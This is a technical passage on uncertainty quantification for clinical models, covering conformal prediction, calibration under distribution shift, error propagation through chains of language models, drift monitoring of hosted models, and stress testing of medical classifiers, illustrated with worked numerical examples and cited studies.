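Suppose there are 99 calibration patients and the target coverage is 90%. Then k is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is 110 ml, a patient with an estimated volume of 1,150 ml gets an interval of 1,040 to 1,260 ml.

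If the new patient is exchangeable with the 99 calibration patients, the new patient's error is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, with n calibration patients and a target of 1 − α, coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no scores are tied, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With only eight calibration patients, a 90% interval would require a ninth error, which does not exist, so the interval has to be infinitely wide. A finite interval requires at least nine calibration patients for a 90% target and at least 19 for a 95% target.

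This argument assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the patients would not change the joint probability of their data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) that this is a weaker assumption than independence. If someone repeatedly draws a marble from an urn and returns it with another of the same colour, each draw affects the next, but any order of the same colours is equally likely. Records from a hospital that replaced its scanner halfway through data collection are not exchangeable, because the later records differ systematically from the earlier ones.

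The guaranteed coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over patients. A hospital has only one calibration set, and if that set contains 99 patients, the hospital's actual coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Intervals can also reach 90% coverage and still be far too wide to be useful, as they would be if the brain volume estimates were random numbers.

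For a yes-or-no outcome, the score can be 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true outcome. The result is then a set of outcomes. If q is 0.6, the set includes every outcome with a probability of at least 40%, so the set for a patient with a 45% risk of death contains both "dies" and "survives". With a smaller q, some sets may be empty.

### Coverage within groups

If coverage is 92% in nine tenths of patients and 72% in the rest, the average is 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 72 = 90%. A guarantee of 90% average coverage therefore holds, even though the intervals miss the true value for 28% of the smaller group.

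Coverage can be much lower within one class than overall. You, Ou and colleagues (2026) predicted deaths among intensive care patients with a 90% coverage target in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*. One model's prediction sets included the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients but for only 16.1% of those who died. Fewer than 11% of patients died, so sets containing only "survives" would have achieved about 89% coverage. *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* reports 90.0% overall coverage on pneumonia images, but 84.2% in one class and 92.0% in the other.

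The usual remedy, Mondrian conformal prediction, calculates a separate q for each group. The guarantee then holds within every group if new patients are exchangeable with the calibration patients in their own group. However, each q is based on fewer patients. If 20 of 200 calibration patients belong to a minority group, that group's coverage has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, compared with 2 for the other 180. Dividing the 20 by sex and three age bands would leave three or four in each subgroup, too few for any finite 90% interval.

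Groups can be defined by the outcome, even though it is unknown for a new patient. The method compares the score for "dies" with the threshold from patients who died, and the score for "survives" with the threshold from those who survived. When You et al. calibrated by outcome and predicted risk together, coverage of deaths rose to 90.8%, but 63.7% of patients received a prediction set containing both outcomes, which does not help a clinician.

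Their main experiment grouped patients by whether their record contained a particular measurement, chosen because its availability varied most between hospitals. It tested three types of model on each of two data sets, one with 106,488 records from 82 hospitals and the other with 58,879 patients from six units of another hospital. Grouping brought coverage for the worse-covered group closer to 90% in all six comparisons, by a median of 1.9 percentage points. Within individual hospitals in the larger data set, however, the gain shrank for all three models, and for one it became a slight loss that could be due to chance. Errors at individual hospitals can cancel out in pooled figures, as when coverage of 86% at one hospital and 94% at another averages to the 90% target.

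*Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) requires prediction sets to reach the target coverage at every hospital. These sets must be large enough for the hospital with the most variable outcomes, so they are usually larger than necessary elsewhere.

### CASCADE

*CASCADE Conformal Prediction* (Diaz-Rincon, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a two-stage pipeline for Parkinson's disease. A classifier predicts whether a hospital patient's medication needs to change, and a second model predicts the percentage change in dose. Standard conformal prediction gives every patient an interval of the same length, whether the classifier was 99% or 55% sure that a change was needed. CASCADE adjusts the length using a single measure of the classifier's uncertainty, rather than passing a range of possible inputs through the pipeline as sampling does.

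That measure comes from Venn-Abers prediction, which calibrates the classifier's probability twice. It adds the new patient to the calibration data as someone who did not need a change, fits a rising step function from classifier scores to observed frequencies, and reads off the patient's probability, p₀. It then repeats this with the patient as someone who did need a change, which gives p₁. The width of the interval is

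u(x) = p₁(x) − p₀(x)

If four calibration patients share the new patient's step and two of them needed a change, then p₀ is 2/5, p₁ is 3/5 and the width is 0.20. With 98 patients on the step, half of whom needed a change, the width would be about 0.01. The width therefore reflects the number of comparable patients, and a patient with a probability near 55% can still have a narrow interval.

CASCADE converts the width into a scaling factor:

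σ(x) = 1 + β[u(x)/ū − 1]

where ū is the average width in the calibration set and β controls how strongly the intervals respond. Diaz-Rincon and colleagues used β = 0.7, so a patient with half the average width has a factor of 0.65 and one with twice the average has 1.7. The method divides each calibration error by that patient's factor:

Sᵢ = |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| / σ(xᵢ)

It takes the quantile Q of these scaled scores and gives a new patient the interval f(x) ± Qσ(x). If Q were 5 percentage points of dose change, the two patients would get intervals of ±3.25 and ±8.5 points.

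The data came from 631 hospital admissions at University of Florida Health, and the target coverage was 80%. The table compares CASCADE with standard conformal prediction and with a Mondrian version that calibrated separately in three groups defined by Venn-Abers width. Interval lengths are in the paper's units of dose change.

| Classifier uncertainty | Standard coverage | Standard length | Mondrian coverage | Mondrian length | CASCADE coverage | CASCADE length |
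|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 81.1% | 0.113 | 80.3% | 0.090 | 69.7% | 0.069 |
| Medium | 86.5% | 0.113 | 88.8% | 0.090 | 82.0% | 0.100 |
| High | 85.4% | 0.113 | 92.7% | 0.181 | 91.7% | 0.292 |
| All | 84.0% | 0.113 | 86.5% | 0.118 | 80.1% | 0.148 |

Intervals for low-uncertainty patients were 38.9% narrower than standard ones, but their coverage was only 69.7%, so they were too narrow for the patients whose predictions appeared most certain. Diaz-Rincon and colleagues consider the low coverage an acceptable trade-off for precision. The Mondrian version met the coverage target in all three groups and still narrowed the low-uncertainty intervals by 20%.

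CASCADE intervals were on average 31% longer than the standard ones. Their Winkler score, which adds a penalty for missed values to the interval's length, was also worse (0.392 compared with 0.282). With intervals of equal length, coverage was similar in all three groups, which suggests that the Venn-Abers width did not predict the dose error well enough to justify such strong scaling. The comparison of β values also contains the same coverage figures as the main results, so the researchers appear to have chosen β using the test patients.

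The main evaluation included only patients whose medication actually changed, but a hospital can't know in advance who they are. An appendix reports a more realistic test, which selects the patients for whom the classifier predicted a change. CASCADE had no overall advantage in this test. Its intervals had 80% coverage and an average length of 0.684, compared with 79.4% and 0.662 for the standard method and 82.1% and 0.625 for the Mondrian version. All three methods had much longer intervals than in the main evaluation, probably because the selected patients included some who needed no change.

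### Conformal risk control for segmentation

Coverage counts each prediction as right or wrong, but the outline of a tumour can be partly right. Conformal risk control replaces the yes-or-no count with a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of an outline's errors that a warning system misses. For each setting λ of the system, Lᵢ(λ) is the loss for calibration case i. The method chooses the setting with the fewest warnings that satisfies

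[Σ Lᵢ(λ) + 1] / (n + 1) ≤ δ

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss in the new case. The expected loss is then at most δ if the cases are exchangeable and more warnings never increase the loss. With 49 calibration cases and a limit of 20%, the average calibration loss must be at most 18.4%.

*Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (Paul, Shovo and Lee, 2026) uses conformal risk control to help clinicians check outlines of skin lesions and breast tumours. One network draws the outline and another estimates the probability that each pixel is wrong. The system flags pixels for review when this probability exceeds a threshold. Most errors lie along the outline, so a single threshold can meet the overall limit on missed errors while still missing many that are farther away, such as those covering a whole lobe of a lesion. Paul and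 colleagues therefore calibrated one threshold for pixels within 5 pixels of the outline and another for the rest of the image.

They tested the system on 325 skin images and 98 breast ultrasound images, with a 20% limit on missed errors.

| Images and method | All errors missed | Errors away from the outline missed | Image area marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, one threshold | 18.1% | 31.8% | 9.8% |
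| Skin, two thresholds | 19.0% | 19.3% | 11.4% |
| Breast, one threshold | 17.9% | 36.4% | 15.1% |
| Breast, two thresholds | 18.8% | 20.9% | 20.0% |

The extra marked area does not explain the improvement, because marking the riskiest 11.4% of every skin image, wherever those pixels lay, still missed 33.1% of the errors away from the outline. However, the workload for reviewers is uneven. In the worst 5% of breast images, the system marked at least 38.5% of the area. The system also misses lesions that both networks overlook, because no reasonable threshold will mark pixels with a very low estimated risk. The guarantee assumes that the images are independent, which nobody can check for the breast images because they have no patient identifiers and several may come from one woman.

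### Recalibration after a shift

A shift breaks exchangeability, so the coverage guarantee no longer holds. If errors in brain volume were normally distributed and a new scanner doubled them, a 90% interval would cover only 59% of patients. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that coverage fell to 22–25%, against a 90% target, when kidney disease models were applied to a very different set of patients. Two of the models still gave almost every patient a single answer, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong.

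Calibrating within groups does not prevent this. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer, 2026) sets a separate threshold for each of 12 abdominal organs so that the network misses on average no more than 10% of an organ's volume. This limit held in the original data, but seven organs exceeded it on 163 scans from another collection, and the missed share of the duodenum rose from 6% to 30%. Both adrenal glands stayed within the limit only because their threshold was zero, which marks the entire scan as adrenal gland.

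The most dependable fix is to recalibrate on local patients whose outcomes are known. In Paul and colleagues' test on 200 skin images from another source, the original thresholds missed 26.2% of errors away from the outline. Recalibrating on 100 of the images and testing on the other 100 lowered the miss rate to 19.3%, averaged over repeated random splits. The rate still exceeded 20% in 41% of the splits, which the guarantee allows because it limits only the average. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports 90.2% coverage for a 90% target after recalibration on 1,000 external images.

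The number of local cases a hospital needs depends on the task and on how strong a guarantee it wants. Adhikary and colleagues needed 10 to 15 scans to control the average loss for six easier organs, including the liver and kidneys. They needed 25 to be 90% confident that the threshold from one particular calibration set would keep the average loss within the limit. For the gallbladder, duodenum and adrenal glands, even 100 scans did not produce a usable threshold, so the hospital needs a better network for those organs.

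### Weighting by the ratio of densities

If local outcomes are not yet available, a hospital can reweight the old calibration patients to resemble its new ones. The weight w(x) is the density of inputs x among new patients divided by their density among calibration patients. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) sets out the formula, in which calibration patient i counts for a share

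pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / [Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x)]

of the total. The new patient's own share, w(x) divided by the same sum, counts as an infinite error. The threshold q is the smallest score at which the shares add up to 1 − α.

For example, a calibration set might contain 80 younger and 20 older patients, while half of the new hospital's patients are older. Each younger patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each older one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Suppose an interval of ±50 ml misses 4 of the younger and 6 of the older patients. It misses 10% of the calibration set, but the weighted share of misses is (4 × 0.625 + 6 × 2.5)/100 = 17.5%, so the weighted method would widen the interval.

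For images or long records, the densities are unknown. *Quantifying Volumetric Risk* (2026), which calculates intervals for volumes in 3D scans, trains a classifier to distinguish new patients from calibration patients. If the classifier gives a patient a probability p of being new, that patient's weight is p/(1 − p) multiplied by the ratio of the number of calibration patients to the number of new patients.

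Weighting makes three demanding assumptions:

- **The relation between inputs and outcome has not changed.** Weighting corrects only covariate shift. Adhikary and colleagues chose local recalibration because they could not assume this for a new set of scans.
- **The calibration set includes patients like the new ones.** *KMM-CP* (2026) states this as a condition of the coverage theorem. No weight can make up for a complete absence of children, for example.
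- **The weights are accurate.** *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) proves that coverage falls by no more than the average absolute error in the weights. An average error of 0.1 could therefore reduce 90% coverage to 80%.

Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size, which is (Σw)²/Σw². In the age example, 100 calibration patients give an effective sample size of 64. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) shows that very large or badly estimated weights can severely reduce coverage. It proposes capping the weights and setting a slightly higher coverage target to compensate.

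Clinical results are mixed. In *COMPASS*, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and Balakrishnan (2025) estimated the area of skin lesions and of colorectal tissue in microscope images, and created shifts by changing the proportion of difficult cases between the calibration and test sets. Weights based on the known class of each image did not restore the target coverage for skin lesions. The only method that reached 90% in both tasks used features from deep inside the segmentation network to calculate the weights and construct the intervals. Conditions were favourable because the calibration and test sets came from the same image collection and overlapped considerably. Cheung and colleagues warn that the weights may be inaccurate after a large shift.

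*A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, however, reports that coverage for pancreatic cancer subtypes in a comparison between real cohorts was 84.7% both with and without weighting, below the 95% target. One possible reason is that the relation between inputs and subtype differed between the cohorts, which weighting cannot correct.

### Adjusting the target online

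Adaptive conformal inference instead learns from each new outcome. It keeps a working error rate αₜ, which determines the quantile for the next patient, and updates it by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the last interval missed the true value and 0 if not. With a 10% target and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which widens the next interval. Each success raises it by 0.001. The rate is therefore stable when one interval in ten misses.

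*OmniST* (2026) explains that this brings the long-run error rate to the target for any sequence of data, even if the data are not exchangeable, because the working rate cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the interval is infinitely wide and cannot miss, and above 1, it is empty and always misses. After T patients, the observed error rate differs from the target by at most about 1/(γT). With γ = 0.01, this limit is 10 percentage points after 1,000 patients and 1 point after 10,000. A larger γ responds faster but makes the intervals fluctuate more.

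The guarantee is an average over time, so coverage can be poor for months after a change, or permanently poor in a small group. Intervals can also become too wide to use. In tests mainly on supply-chain data, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that online adjustment recovered 72 percentage points of coverage in one task, but the resulting sets contained 74 to 89% of the 459 possible answers. The method also needs the true outcome soon after each prediction. A laboratory value may arrive within an hour, but if a model predicts death within 30 days, a patient's survival is known only after a month, and until then the method uses the old error rate.

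## How errors accumulate in chains of language models

In some pipelines, every stage is a large language model, a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For example, one model might extract findings from a patient's notes, a second might reason about the diagnosis and a third might recommend treatment. The variance formulas for brain volumes and risk scores do not apply to these chains. "Pneumonia" and "heart failure" have no average, and therefore no variance. Text also has no slope, because a tiny change can reverse its meaning, as when the first model drops the word "no" from "no sign of bleeding". Monte Carlo sampling still works, but it is slow and requires a way to decide when two differently worded answers agree. A faster alternative is to estimate the probability that each stage's text is wrong.

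### Confidence in a single output

A language model assigns a probability to every token it generates, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.66, while a wordier answer of 12 such tokens gives 0.28, even if both name the same diagnosis. Averaging per token corrects for length, but many suppliers do not reveal token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned them.

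Any supplier's model can be asked how sure it is, but *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* notes that models tend to state high confidence whether they are right or wrong.

A third method is to ask the model the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups. If seven of ten answers are pneumonia, two are heart failure and one is pulmonary embolism, the entropy is 0.80. Without grouping, ten different wordings would give 2.30, the same as ten different diagnoses. The method can't detect an error that the model repeats every time.

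All three methods can miss inherited errors. A model that reasons correctly from wrong findings may be confident, consistent and wrong.

### The PropUQ-MAS recurrence

*PropUQ-MAS* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates a risk for each output that accounts for errors from earlier stages. Let u be the probability that a stage makes an error of its own, and rₚ the probability that an earlier output p is wrong. The acceptance aₚ is the probability that the stage relies on p when p is wrong, instead of challenging it.

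The stage inherits an error from p with probability aₚrₚ, so it avoids one with probability 1 − aₚrₚ. Its output is correct only if it makes no error of its own and inherits none. If all these events are independent, their probabilities multiply:

P(correct) = (1 − u) × Π(1 − aₚrₚ)

The risk of an error is therefore

r = 1 − (1 − u) × Π(1 − aₚrₚ)

Suppose the three clinical models introduce errors at rates of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05, and each later model passes on 90% of the errors it receives.

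| Stage | Calculation | Risk of error |
|---|---|---|
| Extract findings | no earlier stage | 0.05 |
| Reason | 1 − 0.90 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.05) | 0.14 |
| Recommend | 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.14) | 0.17 |

The recommendation has a 17% risk of being wrong, more than three times the last model's own error rate. If that model accepted only 30% of the faulty reasoning it received, the risk would fall to 9%, lower than the risk that its input was wrong.

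### Independence and self-reported acceptance

The recurrence assumes that errors from different inputs are independent. Suppose two models read the same report, each with a 10% risk of error, and a third accepts 90% of errors from either. The recurrence puts the chance of inheriting an error at 17%. If the two readers are copies of one model and always fail together, the chance is only 9 to 10%. But the third model may be less likely to challenge two readers who agree, which would raise the acceptance. The formula also includes no direct benefit from a second opinion, so with u and the acceptances fixed, another input can only raise the risk, even if it contains the right answer.

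The other assumption is that a stage's own errors are independent of those it inherits. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading input can increase both. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the effect of dependence for two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ:

P(both correct) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two steps in a chain have success rates of 0.95 and 0.90 and their errors are independent, the risk of at least one error is 14.5%. A correlation of 0.3 between the errors lowers the risk to 12.5%, because more of them fall in the same runs. Lin and colleagues found this pattern when a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, carried out tasks in a simulated household. In their study, 62.2% of runs completed 20 steps without a mistake, compared with the 49.0% expected from multiplying the separate success rates.

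Wrong estimates of u can cause more error than dependence. In chains of four questions, Lin and colleagues attribute about ten times as much error to overconfidence in individual answers as to dependence between them. Stated confidence can also become less accurate during a run. In the household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B underestimated its chance of success by 12 percentage points in the first ten steps and overestimated it by 42 points in the last ten. A much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was overconfident by 25 points early in a shorter task and by 61 points late, although the late figure comes from only 13 observations.

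Nobody can observe acceptance directly while a chain is running, because nobody yet knows which inputs are wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore ask each model to rate, from 0 to 1, how far it relied on each input. When an input was wrong, the next model repeated the error in 5% of cases with the lowest ratings and 97% of those with the highest.

Yet the self-reported ratings hardly improve the final result. For one model, Qwen3-8B, the AUROC for detecting wrong answers to medical questions was 0.600 using only the last stage's stated confidence. Adding the earlier stages' uncertainty, with every acceptance fixed at 1, raised it to 0.785. Using the self-reported ratings instead of the fixed value gave 0.791, so a hospital could leave the ratings out with little loss.

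### Results on medical exam questions

Those questions came from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. In the sequential chain, one model plans, a second criticises the plan, a third refines it and a fourth answers. The AUROC here measures how well the estimated risk separates wrong answers from right ones.

| Model | Token probability alone | With PropUQ-MAS | Stated confidence alone | With PropUQ-MAS |
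|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.649 | 0.742 | 0.428 | 0.607 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.754 | 0.842 | 0.600 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.734 | 0.835 | 0.588 | 0.756 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.635 | 0.668 | 0.627 | 0.674 |

Gains were less reliable in other arrangements. When four copies of Qwen3-8B exchanged messages freely, the AUROC based on token probability rose only from 0.812 to 0.821. When Qwen3-14B summarised the answers of three specialists, the AUROC based on stated confidence fell from 0.681 to 0.664.

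These are small open models answering exam questions that have one correct option and supply the facts needed to find it. Patient records, by contrast, are often incomplete or contradictory. Liu and colleagues tested how well the risks rank answers, but not whether they are calibrated. A hospital could use the risks to decide which recommendations to review first, but it should not assume that 17% of recommendations with a risk of 0.17 are wrong.

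### UProp

*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) divides the uncertainty at each step into the part inherited from earlier steps and the part the step adds. It uses entropy and mutual information to do this, as Feiner and colleagues did for knee images.

An exact calculation would have to follow every possible sequence of decisions, which means 625 paths for four steps with five options each. UProp samples five options at each step but continues from only one, so each run needs 20 outputs. It then averages over several runs. It estimates inherited uncertainty from how much the chosen option differs from the alternatives. The next step's response cancels out of the final formula, so a step is counted as inheriting an earlier disagreement even if the disagreement didn't affect it.

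Duan and colleagues report AUROC gains of 2.3 to 11% over methods that assess each step separately, on computer tasks and questions that require several searches. When Liu and colleagues tested UProp on MedQA with Qwen3-8B, it reached an AUROC of 0.650 and took 11.3 seconds per question, while their own method reached 0.842 in 1.3 seconds. They wrote their own version of UProp because no official code was available, so the comparison may understate its performance.

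### Errors that become harder to catch

An error can also change form as it moves along the chain. A first model might copy a creatinine of 2.8 mg/dL as 0.8. The second would calculate normal kidney function, and the third would write that the patient can have the full dose. The wrong number may no longer appear in the recommendation.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured this effect with financial data. Their chain extracted figures from company reports, calculated changes, wrote a summary and reviewed it. They planted 346 errors after the first stage, for example by changing a dollar amount by 15–40%. Without the source documents, GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of them in the first stage's output, 60.4% in the second's, 53.2% in the third's and 50.9% in the final report.

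In another experiment, an automatic check compared figures with the correct ones. With no check, 60.7% of the errors remained in the final report. Checking after every stage cut this to 16.2%, but checking only at the end left 58.4%. This comparison overstates the effect of timing, because the check at the end could only flag errors, while the earlier checks passed corrections to the next model.

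The first check caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three checks together caught 76.9%. The later checks mostly missed the same errors as the first. If the checks had failed independently, only 10.6% of errors would have escaped all three, but 23.1% did. For a hospital, this suggests comparing extracted findings with the patient's record before any model reasons from them.

In a third of the cases where a check caught an error, the next model removed the wrong figure without inserting the right one. Singh and Pawar expect detection rates to differ in medical summaries, where facts are often less clear-cut than in accounts.

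### Tests on clinical text

An extra stage can make a clinical system worse in ways that tests on synthetic data do not reveal. *TimeTox* (2026) processes cancer trial protocols to extract the number of days that patients must spend on health care. A two-stage version scored 100% on synthetic protocols but gave highly variable results on real ones. A single-stage version scored 41.5% on the synthetic protocols, but 95.3% of its results on real protocols were clinically acceptable.

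Some chains tolerate early errors. For *Dementia-R1* (2026), a language model extracted clinical measures from dementia notes, and an audit of 600 notes found 11 errors. Much higher error rates barely affected the later prediction of how patients would fare. The errors were random, but a systematic error, such as always taking an outdated score, might do more harm.

In other chains, one wrong word is enough to make the final output wrong. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, used speech recognition to transcribe calls to heart patients and a language model to record the patients' outcomes. The transcription software confused a Chinese word with one that sounds like "dead", and the model reported a death although the rest of the conversation contradicted it.

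Separate records of each step make such errors easier to trace. The cancer-guideline system in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) extracts the facts, calculates the cancer's stage by fixed rules and then selects a treatment. A doctor who disagrees with the treatment can see which step went wrong.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends at most three stages when language models check clinical text in sequence. This limit is provisional because the review's error correlations come from general research on language models rather than from clinical tasks.

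### Supplier updates, prompts and retrieval sources

A chain of language models can drift even when the patients, equipment and clinical practice stay the same. Suppliers can update a hosted model, its safety rules or its servers without changing its address, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes. A fixed version label does not prevent this, because the supplier can still change the configuration behind it. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that published test results may then describe a different system from the one in use.

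On three dates, Shi and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the same telephone interviews from one hospital. The table compares GPT-4's answers with those of human experts.

| Date | Overall agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 87.5% | 96.1% | 90.8% |
| January 2024 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 80.8% |
| April 2025 | 87.3% | 91.7% | 97.5% |

Overall agreement was almost the same at the first and last dates, but by the last date the model missed about twice as many events and raised far fewer false alarms. A hospital that tracked only overall agreement would not have detected this change.

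The hospital can cause similar changes itself by editing a prompt. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2026) gave a model with 95.3% accuracy two equivalent wordings of each question. In 38 of 1,664 pairs, only one wording produced a correct answer.

Many systems also retrieve guidelines or earlier notes and add them to the prompt. A new edition of a guideline, or a change in how the search ranks results, can alter the recommendation for an identical patient. Some of these changes are improvements, so a hospital has to review the affected cases to tell which.

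### Fixed reference cases

Laboratories test their analysers with control samples of known composition, and a hospital can do the same for a language model with a fixed set of cases. It runs them before and after every known change, and at regular intervals to catch unannounced ones. *RADE* (2026) defines behavioural drift as the probability that a case's outcome differs between versions:

D = P[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

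where g(x) is the system's decision for case x, such as answering or referring the case to a clinician. The hospital estimates D as the share of reference cases whose decision changes.

Suppose an update corrects ten of 200 decisions and makes ten others wrong. Accuracy is unchanged, but D is 10%, and a clinician can review the 20 cases. A language model's decisions can also vary at random, so the hospital should first run the unchanged system twice to see how many differ anyway. Detecting rare changes requires a larger test set. If an update affects 1% of cases, there is a 13% chance that none of the 200 cases will be affected. *RADE* also warns that D misses changes within a category, such as a different dose in two answers that both recommend treatment, so the hospital has to score the content as well.

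Harada (2026), in *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel*, tried a more abstract control, asking ChatGPT 5.4 which of two things was harder, with items ranging from marshmallow and steel to "justice" and "death". The answer stayed the same in all 64 repeated comparisons, while a substantial change to the prompt reversed 3 of 36 comparisons. The test ran on a single day, so it does not show that the panel can detect drift over time. Real clinical cases would also be more informative about patient safety.

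Because the reference patients never change, a lasting change in their results points to the model, prompt or retrieval source. If only the results for current patients change, the hospital should look for a change in its patients or local practice. Saving the output of every stage also shows where in the chain a difference first appears.

A cheaper check can run between these tests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* repeatedly sends a very short prompt and compares the token probabilities. Single-token prompts detected small model changes almost as well as longer prompts. The check shows only that the model has changed, so the hospital should run the clinical cases after an alarm. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes blocking an update until it passes such tests, which is possible only if the supplier keeps the old version available. Otherwise, the hospital has to switch the tool off or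 use the new version while testing it.

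## Stress tests that alter the model's inputs

In a stress test, testers alter the inputs to an unchanged model, for example by darkening an X-ray, deleting a laboratory value or rewording a question. This differs from running fixed reference cases, which reveals changes in the model. Models with the same score on an ordinary test set can behave very differently when conditions change, so such a test set cannot replace stress tests.

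### Underspecification

Developers usually accept a model if it performs well on data they set aside for testing. Many different models may pass this test equally well, and the data do not determine which of them training will produce. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. For example, one network might recognise pneumonia from the lungs alone, while another also relies on the contrast typical of the hospital's scanner. The two networks would perform equally well on test images from that scanner but differently on images from a new one.

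Some faults come from patterns in the training data. Doctors often draw on the skin around suspicious moles, so surgical ink predicts cancer in some image collections, and any well-trained network is likely to learn this. Faults caused by underspecification are less predictable, because one copy of a network may have a fault that another copy lacks, even when both came from the same program and data.

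D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting values for the last phase of training. The copies had similar AUROCs on the standard test set of 3,712 images, but their AUROCs varied more on 287 images from a camera type absent from the training data. Smaller test sets produce more variation, but even after allowing for this, a difference that large would arise by chance only 0.7% of the time. Two copies with almost identical calibration on all four familiar camera types had clearly different calibration on the new one.

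The evidence from skin photographs is weaker. The accuracy of ten copies of another network varied more within some skin types than overall. Chance was unlikely to explain the extra variation for Fitzpatrick type IV (p = 0.03, 798 images) but could plausibly explain it for type II (p = 0.29, 437 images), on a scale from I (palest) to VI (darkest). One p-value of 0.03 among four skin types is weak evidence, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

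Their third medical experiment, the closest to the deterioration score, used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict acute kidney injury within 48 hours. Fifteen models, five for each of three network designs, scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a scale that summarises the PPV at every level of sensitivity. The researchers then shifted the time of day in the test records and deleted blood tests not directly relevant to kidney injury. Like lactate orders, the timing and number of tests partly reflect doctors' routines and suspicions.

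Performance fell, and the gaps between the models widened. Two copies that differed only in their random initialization each changed many decisions, mostly at different points in patients' records. Some of the loss was legitimate, because the deleted tests also carried information about the patients' health. But a model trained without the time stamps did just as well on the unaltered test data, so the models didn't need to rely on the time of day. Because copies of a model can respond differently, a hospital should stress test the exact copy it will use and repeat the test after any retraining.

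### Designing a test

A good stress test changes inputs in ways that could really happen. *MedMNIST-C* (2024) alters images from 12 medical data sets to mimic the faults that each type of equipment produces. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review, warns that tests of language models can use clinically unrealistic cases and alterations.

Suppose the imaginary hospital's potassium analyser sometimes reads too low, by up to 0.4 mmol/L according to its service records. The hospital takes 1,000 past patients who deteriorated, 100 of them on dialysis, and subtracts increasing amounts from their potassium readings. Before the test, it sets the largest acceptable loss of sensitivity at 5 percentage points, overall and in each group, so that it can't look at the results and then pick a limit that the score meets.

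| Potassium reads too low by | Sensitivity, all patients | Dialysis patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mmol/L | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.2 mmol/L | 79% | 76% | 79% |
| 0.4 mmol/L | 77% | 69% | 78% |
| 0.6 mmol/L | 75% | 58% | 77% |

At 0.4 mmol/L, the score passes overall but fails for dialysis patients, for whom its performance drops by 11 points. The error in the last row is worse than any in the service records, but it shows how fast the problem would grow if the analyser became less accurate. The hospital should also test the score on patients who did not deteriorate, since readings that are too high could add false alarms.

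Testing the same patients with and without the error makes the comparison more precise. If 11 of the 100 dialysis patients lose their alert and nobody gains one, the estimated loss has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. With two separate groups of 100 patients, the standard error would be about 6 points.

The potassium error should not change the model's output, because the patient's condition is the same. Brightening or rotating a photograph of a mole should not change it either. Other edits should, such as painting healthy skin over a melanoma, which should lower the predicted risk. A model needs to pass both kinds of test, because one that called every mole benign would be unaffected by brightness, and one that reacted to every edit would respond to the melanoma's removal.

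How a model should respond to an altered input depends on the task. Mirroring a photograph of a mole is harmless, but mirroring a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side, which is a rare condition. Deleting the lactate value removes information, so some change in the predicted risk is reasonable.

### Skin photographs and chest X-rays

In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) tested networks that distinguished melanomas from ordinary moles about as well as dermatologists did. They set the decision threshold to match the dermatologists' sensitivity, then rotated and mirrored the photographs and changed their brightness and contrast. Among 101 lesions from a remote dermatology service, 16 (15.8%) had a predicted risk that crossed the threshold in at least one altered version. The share ranged from 6.5% to 22% across the test sets. The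 median change in predicted risk was only 1.4 percentage points, so most of the lesions that crossed the threshold were probably close to it already.

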